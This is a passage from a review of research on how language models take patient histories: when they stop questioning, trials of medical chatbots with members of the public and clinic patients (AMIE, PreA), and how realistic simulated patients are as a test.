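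The order of the conversation can encourage this tendency. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026), models received a case in instalments, with instructions to wait until they had enough information. When the diagnostic question came first, as it does when someone opens a chat with "what's wrong with me?", some models answered before they had received any facts about the patient. Putting the question last recovered most of the lost accuracy.

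*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests when models stop separately from what they ask, by giving them no choice of what to learn next. Each of its 1,050 cases presents findings from a published case report one at a time, about 26 on average. After each finding, the model either waits or names one of ten conditions. Three other models independently marked the point at which the findings first ruled out all nine wrong conditions, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed.

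Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered before the marked point in 24.6% of cases, and the small model Qwen3-8B did so in 99.1%. Larger and newer models answered early less often, but they sometimes kept waiting after they had enough evidence, or never answered. Extended reasoning made early answers much more common. All seven models tested with it answered early in 94.1% to 99.7% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. A lack of medical knowledge does not fully explain these results, because in the runs that reached the marked point, the models gave the correct condition an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86.

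The standard is stricter than ordinary practice, because doctors can often act safely before ruling out every alternative. Still, when Feng and colleagues held back the early answers until the marked point, accuracy in those cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. A real system could not do exactly this, because nobody would have marked the point in advance.

### Stopping under a question limit

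Limiting the number of questions makes it harder for a model to score well just by asking about everything. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation*, Masuda, Yatsushiro and colleagues (2026) allowed 18 models up to 20 questions in each of 10 invented cases of stroke and related conditions. A neurosurgeon played every patient in Japanese and scored both the history and the actions that followed. Across the eight cases that were not emergencies, models that asked more questions got better history scores (correlation 0.648, 16 models). The researchers describe Gemini 3.1 Pro, which asked notably few questions, as a likely example of premature closure.

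The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems that models should ask more questions. The prompt told models always to cover past illnesses, medication, allergies and social history, so a model that asked more questions was likely to collect more of the required items. There were also clear exceptions. Qwen3-Max used all 20 questions and scored 61.0% on these eight histories, and Kimi K2.6 averaged 16.5 questions and scored 52.5%. Over all ten cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro's history score was 58.6%, about ten points higher than Qwen3-Max's or Kimi K2.6's, and Claude Fable 5's was 87.0%. The test is small, with one run per model and a single scorer who knew which model was answering.

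The right time to stop also depends on how urgent the case is. In an emergency, most questions take too long to ask, but a few checks are still worth the delay. In one emergency case, the patient might have needed a clot-dissolving drug at once, and the instructions were to end the history promptly after confirming the essentials. Five models proposed the drug without checking blood glucose or other laboratory results, which Masuda and colleagues classed as a potentially fatal mistake.

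### Why asking more often doesn't help

In *MedRoundsQA*, longer consultations mostly didn't make models more accurate, though they should if models stop too soon. Accuracy typically levelled off after about 6 to 12 of the 20 turns allowed, although the questions became more relevant.

The models stopped before the limit in 45% to almost 100% of consultations. *MedRoundsQA* calls this early termination, but it doesn't necessarily mean they stopped too soon. The three residents who outperformed the models on the difficult cases averaged 5.6 to 8.5 turns, so they would usually count as stopping early too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the most turns, averaging 18.3, but ranked tenth for accuracy. Across all 15 models, the correlation between average turns and accuracy is about −0.28, which is too weak to distinguish from no relationship with so few models.

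On the difficult cases, HuatuoGPT averaged 5.3 turns and DeepSeek averaged 16, but each diagnosed 15 of the 60 patients correctly. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of consultations found repetition in 57% of the failed ones and fixation on an early idea in 49%.

Models that take different numbers of turns also differ in many other ways, so a better test is to make the same model continue after it would have stopped. *CLIMB* does this with patients who may have several conditions. After up to six more questions, the models' lists of diagnoses matched the true conditions no better than before, and most of the diagnoses they added were wrong. The stopping point also seemed to depend on the prompt. Four open models typically stopped after 8 to 14 questions in this experiment, but after 17 to 20 in the main test, which showed them a running count of their questions.

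The studies disagree less than they seem to, because the models that kept going received different kinds of information.

| Study | What the model received by continuing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Further findings from a case report, until they settled the diagnosis | Accuracy up 29.6–48.4 points in cases answered too early |
| *MedRoundsQA* | Answers to more of its own questions | Accuracy level after about 6–12 turns |
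| *CLIMB* | Answers to more of its own questions | No improvement |
| Wu and Rus | Results of more tests that it had proposed | Errors up from 28.3% with the history alone to 34.3% after all tests |

Waiting helped a great deal when useful evidence was certain to arrive, but did little or nothing when the model had to find that evidence itself. The tests differ in other ways, so this comparison is not proof. It does fit the results from MediQ and *KnowGuard*, where better-chosen questions raised accuracy and sometimes shortened the consultation.

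A model can therefore stop too soon and still gain nothing by asking more questions of the same kind. The doctor who diagnosed a migraine in the woman with the sudden headache stopped before asking about onset. That question would have corrected the mistake, but ten more about light, nausea and her previous migraines would not have. If a model has only questions like those ten left to ask, it is right to stop under the rule at the start of this section, because the next answer isn't worth the patient's time. It needs a better question to correct the diagnosis.

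Breda and colleagues' randomised comparison of chatbots suggests that it is still worth requiring a model to ask the first few questions. Beyond that, a minimum number of questions is a crude remedy. To check whether a minimum would help, a developer can take consultations that ended in the wrong advice and have a clinician choose one more question for each. If the answer changes the model's advice, the model stopped too soon. If the model still doesn't ask that question when made to continue, a longer consultation won't fix the problem.

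## Trials with members of the public and patients

Simulated patients answer any question put to them and never have to act on the advice. A real person has to choose what to type first, interpret the reply and decide whether to stay at home or go to hospital, so information can be lost in both directions. The woman with the sudden headache might not tell a chatbot how fast the pain came on, a decisive fact. Or she might mention it, get a reply that lists migraine, tension headache and a brain bleed, and settle on migraine even though the reply included the right diagnosis.

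### What 1,298 people did with a chatbot's help

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured both losses. The trial recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through a website for paid research volunteers. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, calls it the largest user study yet of chatbots giving medical advice to the public.

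Participants imagined being the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a severe headache while at the cinema with friends. Participants then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants got credit for naming any condition on that list.

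The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios directly, to see how it performed when no facts were missing.

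| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names one from the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants, a drop of 26 points. The drop was larger between the models' replies and the participants' own answers, which named a relevant condition at least 34 points less often.

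The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots, which implies that it named one up to about 48% of the time. The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

The chatbots made no detectable difference to the choice of disposition. Chatbot users chose correctly in under 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group, and both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The models were often wrong even when given the full scenario. GPT-4o chose the right disposition in 64.7% of cases, Command R+ in 55.5% and Llama 3 in 48.8%. Better questions and clearer explanations would probably not have raised the score of Llama 3's users much, because the model itself was so often wrong.

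The researchers also tested the models on 236 examination questions from MedQA about the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the participants who used that model got the scenario right. The researchers also tried simulated users in place of the participants, but the simulated results predicted the participants' results poorly.

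### Facts that never reached the model

To find out what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the information the model needed. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, but the other nine apparently never did. With only 30 conversations, the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

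One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. These are standard things to ask about a known symptom, and the answers could have pointed to gallstones.

Two other conversations closely resemble the headache example. Both participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and dislike of light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly sent one of them to emergency care and told the other, presumably the one who had left out the onset, to lie down in a dark room. The researchers present this as a case of inconsistent answers to very similar messages, but GPT-4o could also have asked how the headache started. The advice to lie down was wrong even without that detail, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and dislike of light can mean meningitis or a bleed and needs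 urgent attention however it began.

Most of these gaps reflect weaknesses in the model's questioning. Participants worked from written scenarios and could have answered almost any reasonable question about the symptoms, so the model could have obtained nearly every missing fact by asking. Participants were also unlikely to choose the right facts unaided, because the researchers had deliberately included irrelevant details in every scenario. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

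Some participants made diagnosis harder. One seems to have deliberately withheld information to test whether the model's suggestions would fit it. Several mostly asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress. A doctor would probably respond to that question by asking what else had been happening, but a chatbot can answer it without asking for more information.

The 26-point fall is better read as an upper limit on the damage from unasked questions, because some of it has other causes. When the models had the full scenario, the researchers asked them for all the relevant conditions. In conversation, a participant might never ask for a list, and the models mentioned only 2.21 conditions on average. A shorter list is less likely to include a relevant condition, even if the model has the same information about the patient. The models also made errors of interpretation.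 In two of the 30 conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the participant gave more details. In another two, it focused on one minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia".

Flashman, chief digital officer of Patient Safety Learning, argues that the public needs to learn how to use these tools. Lessons could help people to give their age, their medicines and a fuller account of their symptoms, but are less likely to help them mention facts they don't realise are important. The woman would have to know that speed of onset matters to volunteer that a headache peaked within a minute, and if she knew that, she may not need the chatbot to tell her to go to hospital.

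Small changes in a doctor's wording can lead patients to share facts they would otherwise keep to themselves. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes a study of 20 family physicians and 224 patients. When the physicians asked whether there was "something else" the patient wanted to discuss, fewer concerns went unaddressed than in the physicians' earlier visits, and the visits did not take longer. A chatbot could easily ask the same question.

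### Advice that never reached the user

Only 34.0% of the conditions that the models mentioned to participants were relevant, so someone picking from them at random would have scored about 34%. Among the conditions that participants gave as their answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were hardly better than chance at telling the good suggestions from the bad.

That is not surprising, since they had turned to the chatbot for knowledge they lacked. The models typically offered two or three possibilities and left the choice to the user. Some participants relied on the model's tone, and one explained a decision by saying that the AI had seemed "pretty confident". Others did better. In a kidney stone scenario, for example, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, and the participant steered the conversation back to the right answer.

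Poor questioning probably makes this problem worse. A model that has not asked how quickly a headache came on cannot tell whether migraine or a bleed is more likely, so it reasonably lists both. Once it learns that the pain peaked within a minute, it can tell the patient to go to hospital now. But better questions alone would not have been enough in this trial. At most about half of the participants who saw a relevant condition in the conversation went on to name it, and that assumes everyone who named one got the idea from the chatbot.

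For safety, it matters less whether people can name the condition than whether they go to the right place. A student with a subarachnoid haemorrhage who goes to an emergency department because a chatbot said the symptoms could be serious is as safe as one who can name the condition. The lack of improvement in people's decisions about what care to seek is therefore the more worrying result, though it is partly due to the models' own poor assessment of urgency.

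The participants were paid £2.25 to take part and were only acting, without pain or fear. People who are really ill might describe their symptoms more fully, or might be too frightened to describe them well. They also have to find their own words, whereas the participants could draw on a written description. Because the control group was acting too, the comparison between groups is more reliable than the exact percentages. Most of the scenarios covered familiar conditions, for which a search engine works well, and chatbots might have a bigger advantage with rare ones.

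The models Bean and colleagues tested are also old. Data collection ended in October 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. The researchers expected newer models to do better on medical tests but thought it unclear whether their users would do better too. Models have quickly improved at skills like choosing the right disposition from a full scenario, so a repeat today would probably find fewer such errors. The Fitbit study by Breda and colleagues is more recent and used people's real symptoms, but its accuracy figures are for the chatbot's diagnoses, which depend on the facts the chatbot received and how it interpreted them. The figures don't measure what users then decided to do.

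### A supervised chatbot in a Boston clinic

In the AMIE study, Brodeur and colleagues tested a system that leads the conversation. Between April and November 2025, patients of a large primary care clinic chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about the complaint, summarised the patient's answers so that the patient could correct any mistakes, and ended with possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The doctor received the transcript and a summary.

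Of 114 patients who started, 100 finished the conversation and 98 also attended the appointment. Each had come about a single complaint. The researchers excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, people whose main language was not English, and anyone who had only a phone to chat on. Participants also tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, such as a woman with a thunderclap headache, so the study provides almost no evidence on whether AMIE finds the red flags that should send someone to hospital.

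One of seven physicians watched each conversation live over a video call, with the patient's screen shared. The physician could stop the chat if anyone was in danger, if AMIE badly upset the patient or might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. None of the physicians stopped a conversation. Afterwards, the physician talked to each patient and corrected any mistakes AMIE had made.

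Sources differ on how often the supervising physicians corrected AMIE or added information. In the preprint, they made remarks to patients on three occasions. In one, the physician ruled out an emergency by asking about symptoms. In another, the physician explained when to seek emergency care. In the third, the physician corrected AMIE's statement that an operation the patient had already had was still to come. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, and news reports of that version give higher figures. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* mentions one hallucination and five conversations with added clinical information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) says that the physicians corrected or added to as many as six conversations.

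The two versions can be reconciled. The wrong date for the operation is probably the hallucination, and the other two remarks are probably among the five additions. That would leave three additions missing from the preprint's count, perhaps because they were minor. On either count, a physician stepped in during roughly 3% to 6% of conversations. The remark about emergency symptoms is the most relevant here because it suggests that AMIE had not asked a red-flag question clearly enough to satisfy the physician watching.

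### How good AMIE's diagnoses and histories were

AMIE's first suggestion matched or nearly matched the final diagnosis for 55 of the 98 patients (56%). The final diagnosis was among its first three suggestions in 75% of cases and among its first seven in 90%.

The final diagnosis was not fully independent of AMIE. The physicians who extracted it from the records did not know what AMIE had suggested, but many of the doctors who wrote those records had read AMIE's list before seeing the patient. In 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so AMIE's list could have influenced it. AMIE was somewhat more accurate in those cases, which fits this explanation but also a simpler one, that minor illnesses need no tests and are easy to recognise. Accuracy was still high in the 46 cases confirmed by a test.

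Independent physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinic's doctors, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors had the advantage of examining the patient and reading both the medical record and AMIE's transcript. With only 98 patients, the lack of a significant difference does not show that AMIE and the doctors were equally good.

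Eight physicians rated the histories using scales that examiners use for trainee doctors, and three of them judged each conversation. Almost all the ratings were favourable. The exceptions were an inadequate family history in four cases, past medical history in two and medication history in one. AMIE left out family history in another 43 cases, but the raters considered this acceptable.

These ratings look far better than the results from *AIPatient Arena*, where every model omitted past history in most consultations. This may be partly because the marker in *AIPatient Arena* could check the conversation against the patient's hospital record, while the physicians in the AMIE study judged whether the questions seemed adequate. That is harder to judge when nobody has mentioned an important fact about the patient. If the headache patient had talked only about nausea and light, a rater might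 have thought the history reasonable. It would be more informative to check what the doctor learned at the appointment that AMIE had missed.

Two conversations suggest that AMIE could bring out concerns the clinic had not recorded. One patient who started a chat turned out to have a concern related to pregnancy, and another had one about mental health, but their charts gave different reasons for the visits. The researchers then had to exclude both patients, so the results do not include what may have been two successes for AMIE's questioning.

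The clinic's doctors filled in a survey for 60 visits. They had read the transcript or summary for 44 of them, and found it helpful for preparing in 33 of those 44. In interviews, they said they could spend less of the visit gathering facts and more of it checking them. One doctor rated the preparation as somewhat harmful because AMIE had listed a possible cancer, which made the patient anxious.

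The study had no control group, so nobody knows whether these visits went better than they would have without AMIE. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the work, and many of the researchers are Google employees. One of the study's leaders announced it on Google's website under a hopeful title (Schaekermann (2026), *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). The evidence for better relationships comes mainly from interviews with 20 patients and ten doctors, all of whom knew they were in a study of a new AI system. Hits Radio quotes the researchers' more careful conclusion that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

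The results also come from two versions of AMIE. After 50 conversations the system had become too slow, so the team replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, but each half of the study is too small to confirm that.

### Randomised trials of intake before a visit

A much larger trial in China did have a control group. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,138 patients or their caregivers at two hospitals to three groups. A third used a chatbot called PreA on their own before seeing a specialist, a third used it with help from staff, and a third did not use it. PreA took a history in about nine exchanges and three and a half minutes, then wrote a report with suggested diagnoses and tests, which the specialist read just before the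 consultation.

Consultations were already very short, averaging 4.41 minutes without PreA, and fell by 28.7% to 3.14 minutes when patients had used it alone. Specialists spent about 11 seconds longer reading PreA's report than the control report, so the net saving was a little over a minute per patient. Patients spent more time in total, because the chat took longer than the time it saved, but they rated communication with the specialist as easier, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44. Help from staff made no significant difference to any of these results, which suggests that most of these patients could use the chatbot by themselves.

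Specialists rated PreA's reports 3.69 out of 5 for helping to coordinate care, compared with 1.73 for the control reports. This is the largest effect but the least convincing, because the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex. Almost any history would have been more useful, including one from a paper form, so the difference in scores does not show that a language model asks better questions than a questionnaire.

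The main outcomes were time and people's opinions of the visit, so the trial gives only indirect evidence on whether PreA obtained the right facts. Specialists wrote notes on the history for about seven in ten patients, and PreA's report agreed with these notes in more than 90% of cases. However, the specialists had read the report before they wrote the notes, so this agreement is not an independent check on its accuracy.

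A different analysis found no detectable difference in the history, diagnosis, tests or treatment recorded in the notes of patients who had used PreA and those who had not. Tao and colleagues see this as a sign that specialists were not simply copying the chatbot, which is reassuring. The notes also show no sign that PreA provided extra facts that changed the specialists' decisions. PreA may have helped them reach the same decisions faster.

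*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate randomised trial by the same research group. Other studies of intake are smaller. Sorin and Klang describe one at a spine clinic, where a chatbot produced more complete histories on an 18-item checklist, although the researchers did not assign patients at random. In another, 31 patients or caregivers gave a history to ChatGPT while waiting in a children's emergency department. Doctors liked the summaries but noticed that they lacked details of earlier visits.

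Sorin and Klang conclude that none of this work shows whether AI helps clinicians identify the patient's main concern more accurately. Thawinwisan and colleagues similarly object that evaluations of these chatbots have mostly measured diagnostic accuracy or satisfaction and neglected the completeness of the history. Human intake is also an imperfect standard. Sorin and Klang cite a study of 6,722 emergency patients in which the patient's and the physician's accounts of the main complaint differed in 32.6% of cases.

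Facts can also be lost between the intake conversation and the doctor, for example if a patient tells the chatbot about black stools and the summary leaves them out. When GPT-4 summarised 100 emergency department notes in one of the studies in the review, 47% of the summaries omitted clinically relevant information. Those were existing notes, and GPT-4 is an old model, so the rate for a current intake system could be much lower. The AMIE study reduced this risk by sending the full transcript with the summary, but a transcript helps only if the doctor has time to read it.

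### Why the results look so different

The figure comparable to AMIE's 90% is the 66% to 73% of conversations in which the public chatbots mentioned a relevant condition, because both are measures of what the AI suggested. The 34% in the trial by Bean and colleagues is for conditions that users named, so the gap between it and AMIE's 90% does not show that an AI-led interview solves the problem.

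The length of the lists also affects the comparison. AMIE reached 90% with up to seven suggestions, while the public chatbots mentioned about two on average. AMIE's first suggestion was right in 56% of cases and its first three included the right one in 75%, so the scores are close when the lists are of similar length. AMIE still had the harder task, because it had to match one final diagnosis in a real patient, whereas the chatbots got credit for any condition on a list that four doctors had compiled from a clear written scenario.

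There is better evidence that who leads the conversation matters. In Breda and colleagues' randomised comparison, chatbots that did not simply let the user lead were about 28% more accurate than those that did. If the chatbots in the trial by Bean and colleagues had improved by the same proportion, they would have mentioned a relevant condition in about 88% of conversations instead of 69%. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies measured different things, but it suggests that chatbots could recover much of the accuracy lost when users described the symptoms by asking them questions.

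AMIE's newer model is probably also part of the explanation, since it ran on Gemini 2.5 and the public chatbots were older. But a newer model does not seem essential for taking a useful history. PreA ran on a small OpenAI model (called GPT-4.0 mini in the paper), and specialists still found its reports useful enough to shorten their consultations.

The biggest difference may be that in the AMIE and PreA studies, a doctor received the history after the conversation, could ask about anything missing, and decided what to do. If AMIE listed seven possible conditions, the patient did not have to choose between them alone, as the user of a public chatbot does. The trial by Bean and colleagues found the larger loss at that step. Professor Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the AMIE study cannot show how safe the approach would be without a doctor,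 because one supervised every conversation and spoke to the patient afterwards.

A developer who makes a public chatbot interview its users therefore has good reason to expect the model to get more of the important facts. But neither clinic study measured whether patients on their own would understand the advice and go to the right place for care. The developer would still have to test that with people who are not about to see a doctor.

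## Whether simulated patients are a fair test

Trials with people are slow and expensive, and leaving a person with a brain bleed to an untested chatbot would be unethical. Most experiments on questioning have therefore used simulated patients. If these patients reveal facts more or less readily than real ones, a doctor model's score will be misleading however carefully researchers grade it.

### How a simulated patient works

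A developer first needs a record for the simulated patient to answer from. For *AgentClinic*, Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to sort examination questions and hospital cases into structured files, then checked each file by hand. The patient model receives only the history and symptoms, so it can't reveal a scan result or the name of the disease. A second model holds the examination findings and test results, and a third holds the diagnosis and grades the doctor model's answer.

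The developer then adds rules of behaviour. Bean and colleagues adapted a prompt from CRAFT-MD for their simulated users. It instructed GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday words, keep its messages fairly short and invent no symptoms. The prompt did not limit how many true facts the simulated patient could volunteer. Other simulators also vary the patient's character. *PatientSim* (2025) combines hospital records with settings for personality, language proficiency, memory of past illness and confusion, which give 37 combinations.

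The rules can go in a prompt, as they do in AgentClinic. The alternative is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of how a patient should behave.

### A talkative patient and a terse one

Suppose a simulated patient has the record of the woman with the sudden headache. One doctor model asks where the pain is, whether light hurts and whether she feels sick. Another also asks how quickly the pain came on. A talkative patient answers the first question by saying that the pain is all over her head and went from nothing to unbearable in about a minute. A terse patient says only that it is all over her head.

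| Doctor model | Talkative patient | Terse patient |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks about onset | Learns of the sudden start, advises hospital | Never learns of it, advises rest at home |
| Asks about onset | Advises hospital | Advises hospital |

With the talkative patient, the two models look equally safe. Only the terse patient exposes the missing question.

Real patients fall somewhere in between. Among the first 1,000 invented headache patients, 50 had a bleed and 40 of those had a sudden onset. If v is the share of those 40 who mention it without being asked, then:

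bleeds caught by the model that never asks = 40 × v

The model that asks catches all 40, whatever share of patients (v) volunteer the fact. The careless model catches all 40 if the simulated patient is fully talkative (v = 1) and none if the patient is terse (v = 0). If half of real patients volunteer the fact, it catches 20. Every simulated patient has some value of v built in, and usually nobody has compared that value with real patients.

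Simulated patients tend to be too talkative. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists oversharing and too little variety as their most common problems, and *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) also describes unprompted oversharing as a documented fault. Three clinicians who rated 20 AgentClinic dialogues gave the patients 6.7 out of 10 for realism and said they were too wordy and repeated the doctor's questions.

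The choice of patient model matters too. When a doctor model asked about recent infections such as a cold or flu, a GPT-4 patient mentioned several colds and also a stomach bug. GPT-3.5 patients more often just repeated the question in their answer. A GPT-4 doctor was right in 52% of cases with GPT-4 patients, 48% with GPT-3.5 patients and 46% with Mixtral patients. With 215 cases these gaps could be chance, but their direction is consistent with talkative patients making the doctor's job easier.

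A simulated patient who volunteers a lot of information can remove the need for questions. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, turned 1,273 examination questions into three-round consultations. Their standard patient opened by describing the history, symptoms and diagnostic findings in detail. The six models' accuracy was within six points of their scores on the written cases, whereas models in Hx2Dx lost 25 to 37 points. Zuo and colleagues suggest that conversation itself did little harm, but their patient had given the models most of what they needed before they asked anything.

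Designers can test directly whether a simulated patient overshares. Liao and colleagues checked whether theirs gave more information than a good question called for, and whether it revealed facts in response to poor questions. Their simulator identifies the type of question before it answers, and it behaved more like human role-players than the other simulators did.

### A simulator trained on real consultations

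Liu and colleagues argue that a prompt alone can't make a model behave like a real patient. Before their experiment on questioning and diagnosis, they used real online consultations to train a patient simulator. They listed labels for the moves that doctors and patients make, such as describing a symptom or voicing a worry, and used GPT-4o to extend the list. GPT-4o then labelled each consultation as a sequence of moves, and the researchers selected good sequences.

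The suitable consultations were too few to train on directly and lacked medical records. The researchers therefore paired random records from another source with random sequences, and had a language model write a consultation to fit each pair. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B on 1,000 of these invented consultations. For comparison, they ran the core AgentClinic prompt on GPT-4 and on the original Qwen model.

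| Measure | Liu and colleagues' simulator | AgentClinic prompt on GPT-4 | Same prompt on Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns that contradict the record | 0.31% | 3.71% | 4.97% |
| Turns that don't address the question | 4.79% | 0.93% | 7.48% |
| Human-likeness, out of 100 | 87 | 31 | 28 |

The difference in contradictions matters because a doctor model that reasons correctly from a false answer would lose marks unfairly. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one contradiction in a five-round consultation is about 17% at the AgentClinic rate and about 1.5% at the new simulator's rate.

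GPT-4o produced all these scores. In spot checks, it agreed with human graders 99% of the time on contradictions, 100% on irrelevant answers and 90.6% on human-likeness. The 99% is limited evidence that GPT-4o can detect contradictions, because a grader that never reported one would also agree with humans on at least 95% of turns. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), which tests an antidepressant decision aid, found that its model grader agreed well with humans overall (a kappa of 0.78) but poorly on the facts that the simulation had altered (0.24).

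The human-likeness score covers emotion, unprompted questions and informal language, which are aspects of style that the simulator was trained to imitate. The score doesn't measure whether the simulator volunteers the facts that a real patient would. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which covers simulated users in general, treats communication style and the amount of information per turn as separate ways they can differ from real people. A simulated patient can sound frightened and use everyday words while still telling the doctor everything in its first message.

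The training method could not have taught realistic disclosure either. The real consultations supplied the order of the moves, but a language model selected the facts for each one. Because the pairing was random, a patient's openness had no connection with the illness, whereas real patients may talk freely about a cough but keep quiet about alcohol.

The rate of irrelevant answers raises a similar problem. Liu and colleagues point out that real patients sometimes don't answer the question, so a lower rate isn't always better. But they give no rate for real patients, so readers can't tell whether 4.79% is too high or too low.

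### Simulated users compared with real ones

The strongest evidence against simulated patients comes from the trial by Bean and colleagues. They repeated their experiment with GPT-4o in place of the human participants and ran ten conversations for each of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot. The simulated users then answered the same two questions as the human participants.

| Result | Chatbot given the full scenario | Simulated users | Real users |
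|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Right disposition | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The simulated users chose the right disposition about as often as the chatbots did when given the full scenario. Real users did at least 12 points worse than the chatbots alone, so a developer with only the simulated results would have wrongly concluded that conversation did not make this decision less accurate.

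Even if simulated users scored too high by a constant amount, they could still reveal which scenarios cause trouble. To check this, the researchers fitted a line for each chatbot relating real users' score in each scenario to simulated users' score. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated users score 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real users also score 10 points higher on average, while a slope of 0 would mean that the simulated score does not help predict the real one. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01 for GPT-4o, −0.17 for Llama 3 and −0.01 for Command R+. For dispositions, they were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20.

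Each line is fitted to only ten scenarios. The slopes for conditions have margins of error between ±0.29 and ±0.51, so a weak relationship is still possible. Each simulated score also comes from only ten conversations, and random variation in those scores would flatten the line. Neither problem explains why the simulated users' average scores were so much higher.

The simulated users were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one. Real users disagreed much more within each combination, so running ten simulated conversations was more like having one person repeat the task than having ten people try it.

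This result applies most directly to public chatbots. The simulated users had to interpret the advice as well as describe their symptoms, and GPT-4o has extensive medical knowledge even when told to act as if it doesn't. In most tests of doctor models, by contrast, the simulated patient only answers questions. Bean and colleagues tried only one prompt and one model, so a better simulator might have predicted the real results more closely.

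### The average patient

Research on psychiatric questionnaires suggests why simulated patients are so alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 models fill in standard questionnaires as patients with a stated severity of illness, then compared their answers with those of real people who had the same total score. The simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. On a nine-item depression questionnaire, the models reported almost every symptom to some degree. They answered "not at all" to at most 4.5% of items, compared with 10–15% for people with moderately severe or severe scores.

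People who fake symptoms don't avoid the answer "not at all" as much as the models do. In one of the datasets, students were told to fake the after-effects of an injury for money. They answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same totals. Models playing an injured student gave that answer at most 0.37 times as often.

The paper explains the lack of variety with a limit on information. If S is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for diagnoses, then:

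S(all answers) ≤ S(description) + Σₖ S(answer k | description)

The first term on the right measures how much the descriptions given to the simulator differ from one patient to the next. The second measures the randomness in each answer once the description is fixed. A description that only names one of four severities contributes at most two bits. Models' individual answers have little randomness, so most of the variety has to come from the descriptions.

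Medical simulators usually have much fuller records, which should help. When the researchers gave models real symptom profiles to put into words, the interviews regained half to two-thirds of the missing variation. But records have gaps, and a model may fill them with whatever is typical of the disease. About 70% of patients with a burst aneurysm report a sudden headache. If their records omitted how the headache began, a simulator might give nearly all of them a sudden one. A doctor model that relied on onset alone would then look safer than it is, because the test would leave out most of the other 30%.

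This lack of variety can also make a model look worse. An AI agent that assessed simulated psychiatric patients placed only a quarter of them in their stated severity band, compared with about half of those with real symptom profiles. Some of its apparent errors came from the simulator, because patients told they were mildly ill often answered as if they were more seriously ill.

### What simulation does well

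Simulation lets a researcher change one thing about a patient and keep everything else the same. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) varies the patient's trust, patience and willingness to volunteer information while keeping the clinical facts fixed. *VeriSim* (2026) compares how doctor models perform with patients who answer clearly and with patients whose answers contain increasing amounts of communication noise. A trial with people could not isolate one difference as well, because a trusting person and a suspicious one also differ in many other ways.

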